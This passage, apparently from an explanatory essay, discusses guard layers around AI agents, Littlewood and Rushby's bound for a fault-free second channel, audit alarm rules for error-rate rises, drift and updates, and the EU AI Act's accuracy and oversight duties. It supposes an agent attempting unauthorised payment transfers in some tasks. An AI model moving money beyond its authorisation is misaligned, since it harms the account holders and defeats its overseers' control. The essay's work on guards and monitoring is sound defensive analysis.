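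They therefore recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components, called guards, that check its actions and intervene. They contrast this dependability perspective with the trustworthiness perspective, which aims to assure the AI itself through training, testing and internal safeguards, and they regard the two as ends of a spectrum. Guards can form layers, as in a nuclear power station, where one system controls normal operation, a second keeps the plant within a safe range, and a third shuts it down if it leaves that range. The case for safety depends on the shutdown system, but the second system makes shutdowns rarer, avoiding disruption and expense.

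An agent that handles payments can have similar layers. The agent checks its own plan, a second model reviews the plan, and conventional software blocks any transfer without a record of verification. The assurance case should rely on the conventional software to prevent unauthorised transfers. The second model is still worth having if it reduces the number of blocked transfers that someone has to resolve.

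Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge a serious limit to the approach, which is that a guard that needs AI to perceive the situation is itself hard to assure. Software can easily check whether a verification record exists, but checking whether an agent has understood what a manager means by "quick" pit stops requires interpreting language. Catching most errors in moderation, medical advice and question answering also requires interpretation. For these errors, guards, different models and human review can support only modest confidence.

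On Bloomfield and Rushby's rough scale, weak assurance corresponds to about one failure in a thousand, modest to one in a million and strong to one in a billion. With 46 wrong results in 1,000, the example falls short of even weak assurance. The system may still be useful, but the case for it can cover only uses where people can tolerate and correct errors. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistically valid testing may provide enough assurance for such uses, provided someone justifies its assumptions. Their approach is most valuable for the few actions that nobody can undo.

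### When failure probabilities may be multiplied

A good guard also makes one way of multiplying probabilities valid. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a protection system with two channels, either of which can make a plant safe. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail, while channel B is so simple that it may have no faults, in which case it never fails.

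The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim they are free of faults, so the requirement was at most one failure per 1,000 demands. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor, and engineers could plausibly argue that the design of this second system was perfect.

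Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it has at least one fault that could make it fail. Then

P(both channels fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

In their proof, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The system cannot fail if B is perfect, so it fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B has a fault does not change from one demand to the next, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on a particular demand. Multiplying the two probabilities therefore gives an upper bound on the probability that the system fails. If p_A is one in 1,000 and p_B is 1%, the bound is one in 100,000.

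Two failure rates do not have this property, because demands that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. The assessor would also have to know the covariance of difficulty, as in the extended version of Eckhardt and Lee's model. So p_B has to be the probability that B has any fault at all, rather than the share of demands on which it fails.

This condition excludes most second stages in deferring systems. A reviewer who gets 15% of cases wrong is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound equals A's failure rate. The same is true of any language model used as a verifier, however rarely it errs. A payment gate in conventional software might qualify, because it enforces only one simple rule.

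Suppose an agent attempts an unauthorised transfer in 1% of tasks, and engineers are 95% sure that the gate has no gaps. The bound is 0.01 × 0.05, or one unauthorised transfer in 2,000 tasks. This is a degree of belief, not a forecast of how often transfers will get through. Over 10,000 tasks, the bound gives an average of five transfers, but there is a 95% chance that none get through and a 5% chance that up to about 100 do.

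There is a second condition, which concerns the assessor's doubts. If A fails in a test because its designers misread the requirements, the assessor should also become less sure of B, whose designers may have misread them too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such common causes into a separate term, C, and use the approximate bound

C + p_A × p_B

They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value of C for a well-analysed protection system, which would double the earlier bound to two in 100,000. For the payment gate, C includes the chance that its rule defines "unauthorised" wrongly. If that chance is 1%, it adds twenty times as much to the bound as the product does, and making the gate's code more reliable would hardly lower the bound.

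If a test finds even one way for B to fail, the claim that B is perfect no longer holds, and Littlewood and Rushby require the whole channel to be replaced. A payment gate, for example, can fail this way if it leaves out one of the tools that can move money. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the analysis to channels that are only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. None of this work justifies multiplying the error rates of two language models.

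### Auditing the accepted cases

Accepted cases get no further review, so the operator has to audit a random sample of them, as with the answers that a verifier accepts. The auditors should decide each case without seeing the model's answer.

Suppose the system receives 1,000 cases a day and the operator audits a tenth of the 800 that the model accepts. At the usual error rate of 2%, the 80 audited cases contain 1.6 errors on average. If the rate doubles to 4%, they contain 3.2. The operator can't reliably tell the two rates apart from one day's audit, because the audit has a 22% chance of finding three or more errors at the usual rate and a 37% chance of finding two or fewer at the doubled rate.

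The operator therefore needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. The table compares three such rules, assuming the errors are independent and the doubling happens suddenly at the start of a day or week.

| Alarm rule | False alarms at a 2% error rate | Average time to detect 4% | Time for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more errors in a day | one every 45 days | 4.6 days | 13 days |
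| 6 or more errors in a day | one every 184 days | 9.9 days | 29 days |
| 20 or more errors in a week | one every 97 weeks | 9.6 days | 21 days |

The weekly rule is the best choice for most purposes. It detects the doubling about as fast on average as the rule of six errors a day, with far fewer false alarms. But the doubling still goes undetected for about ten days, and there is a 7% chance that it goes undetected for more than two weeks. During that time the model makes 16 extra errors a day, or 336 in three weeks. If the auditors take a few days to decide their cases, detection takes that much longer.

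An increase in rarer errors takes longer to notice. If the error rate doubles from its normal 0.2% to 0.4%, the operator needs ten weeks to collect as many errors as the weekly rule uses. For rare and serious errors, the operator has to audit many more cases or rely on guards.

Errors are more common among cases with low confidence scores, so auditing more of those cases finds more errors to correct. In the earlier example, the 100 accepted cases closest to the threshold contained 6 of the 16 errors. Auditing 40 of these and 40 of the other 700 would find about 3.0 errors a day, compared with 1.6 for a random sample of 80. But the estimate of the total number of errors would be slightly less precise, because each error found among the 700 would count as 17.5 in the estimate. The operator would also have to weight the results, or the error rate would look almost twice as high as it is.

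Auditing 80 accepted cases adds 40% to the 200 cases that reviewers already handle, so the audit probably needs its own staff. The reviewers' decisions also need checking. If a second person independently decided 20 of the 200 deferred cases each day, the sample would contain three of the reviewers' errors on average.

Faster signals can supplement the audit. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety performance indicators, measurements that test the smaller claims in an assurance case. For example, a self-driving car should not hit pedestrians, and a supporting claim might be that it keeps at least a metre away from them. If it often comes closer, that is a warning before anyone gets hurt. In a deferring system, the operator can watch the share of cases handed on, the longest wait and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

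The share of cases handed on can reveal a change within a day. If the model normally hands on 200 of 1,000 cases a day, chance alone will rarely move that number by more than 25, so a rise to 250 is noticeable at once. But the share can also change for harmless reasons, and it may not change when the model becomes confidently wrong about a new kind of case. The audit is meant to find that failure, and an operator who watched only the share could miss it.

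### Drift, updates and changed thresholds

Drift is a change in the cases or in their right answers while the system stays the same. A forum's users may invent new insults, or a clinic may start to see patients with a new disease. If the error rate rises from 2% by a tenth of a percentage point a month, it doubles in 20 months, but no month looks much worse than the one before. The operator should compare audit results with the rate in the assurance case, not with last month's results. An audit of 80 cases a day covers 7,280 in a quarter, which is enough to distinguish 2.5% from 2.0%, since the expected numbers of errors are 182 and 146 and chance variation is only about 12.

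When an alarm goes off, the operator can raise the threshold immediately. With the same model and cases, this can't increase accepted-error risk, because the model accepts no new cases. But it gives the reviewers more work. If deferrals rise from 200 to 300 a day, the evidence that reviewers decide well and on time at 200 a day no longer applies. A plan made in advance could include extra staff or a list of cases that can safely wait.

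Lowering the threshold is riskier because the model then accepts cases it did not accept in the test. The operator needs new labelled cases to support the new setting. Small changes elsewhere can have similar effects. A new prompt can shift the confidence scores, and a new screen can change what reviewers notice. The assurance case should list the changes that invalidate each premise, so that whoever makes them knows which evidence to renew.

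A model update usually affects all the premises. One way to test it is to run the new version in parallel on live cases without using its decisions. If the two versions lead to different final results in only 60 of 1,000 cases, labelling those 60 is enough to count how many more or fewer errors the new version makes on the sample, because both are right or both are wrong on the rest. However, for this comparison, reviewers must also decide the cases that only the new version would pass to them, and they may act differently once it is live. The comparison also shows only whether the update is an improvement, so if the old version's error rate was out of date, the new version still needs a full test.

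Fresh certification means freezing the new arrangement, drawing new cases and counting failures as in the original test. Repeating the test often makes a false pass more likely. If a system is always just over its limit and has a 5% chance of passing each monthly test by luck, the chance that it passes at least once in a year is 46%. An operator who recertifies monthly and wants 95% confidence over the whole year should allow only about a 0.4% chance of a false pass each time.

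The operator can also introduce an update gradually. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called bootstrapping, in which a small number of copies run first and each period without failures justifies somewhat wider use in the next. They cite Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, as a critic of bootstrapping that rests only on tests and accumulated experience. According to them, he accepts bootstrapping where there is already good reason for confidence, but notes that early users bear more risk than later ones. Reid and colleagues also recommend staged testing for systems of agents. The operator of a deferring system could give the new version a tenth of the cases at first, so that the same audit of 80 cases a day would cover all the cases it accepts.

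### What the rules require

The European Union's main rules are in the AI Act, which imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, the category includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

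The EU AI Act's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The consistency requirement gives operators a legal reason to care about drift and updates as well as initial testing. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 15*, the instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them.

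Article 14, in the version adopted in 2024, requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. These are sensible conditions for good review, but a reviewer can meet all of them and still get 15% of the deferred cases wrong.

Medical regulators have come closer to asking about the combined system. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that developers should focus on the performance of the human-AI team, not only the model in isolation. This would favour reporting system risk over selective risk. But the principles are guidance, and they do not specify how to measure the team's performance.

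None of the three sets a numerical target for errors. Article 14 comes closest. It generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on a remote biometric identification, but it sets no limit on how often both may be wrong. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure accuracy (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*). *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) offers its legal and technical analysis as a contribution to that work and to the standards that will support the Act.

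A good reason not to write one reliability figure into law is that an error about an acne cream does less harm than an error about chest pain. Other industries still use numbers. Littlewood and Rushby report that British assessors commonly refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, whatever its makers calculate. Such a limit prevents overconfidence without setting how safe each system must be.

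Without such figures, the provider chooses both the measure and the level. On a plain reading of Articles 14 and 15, the provider in the example could declare an error rate of 2.0% on accepted cases and give trained reviewers the power to override the model. Nobody would have to publish that 4.6% of cases end in a wrong result, or that 6.3% end in a wrong or late one. A buyer can ask for those figures in the contract, along with the version and dates of the test and the results of audits since then.
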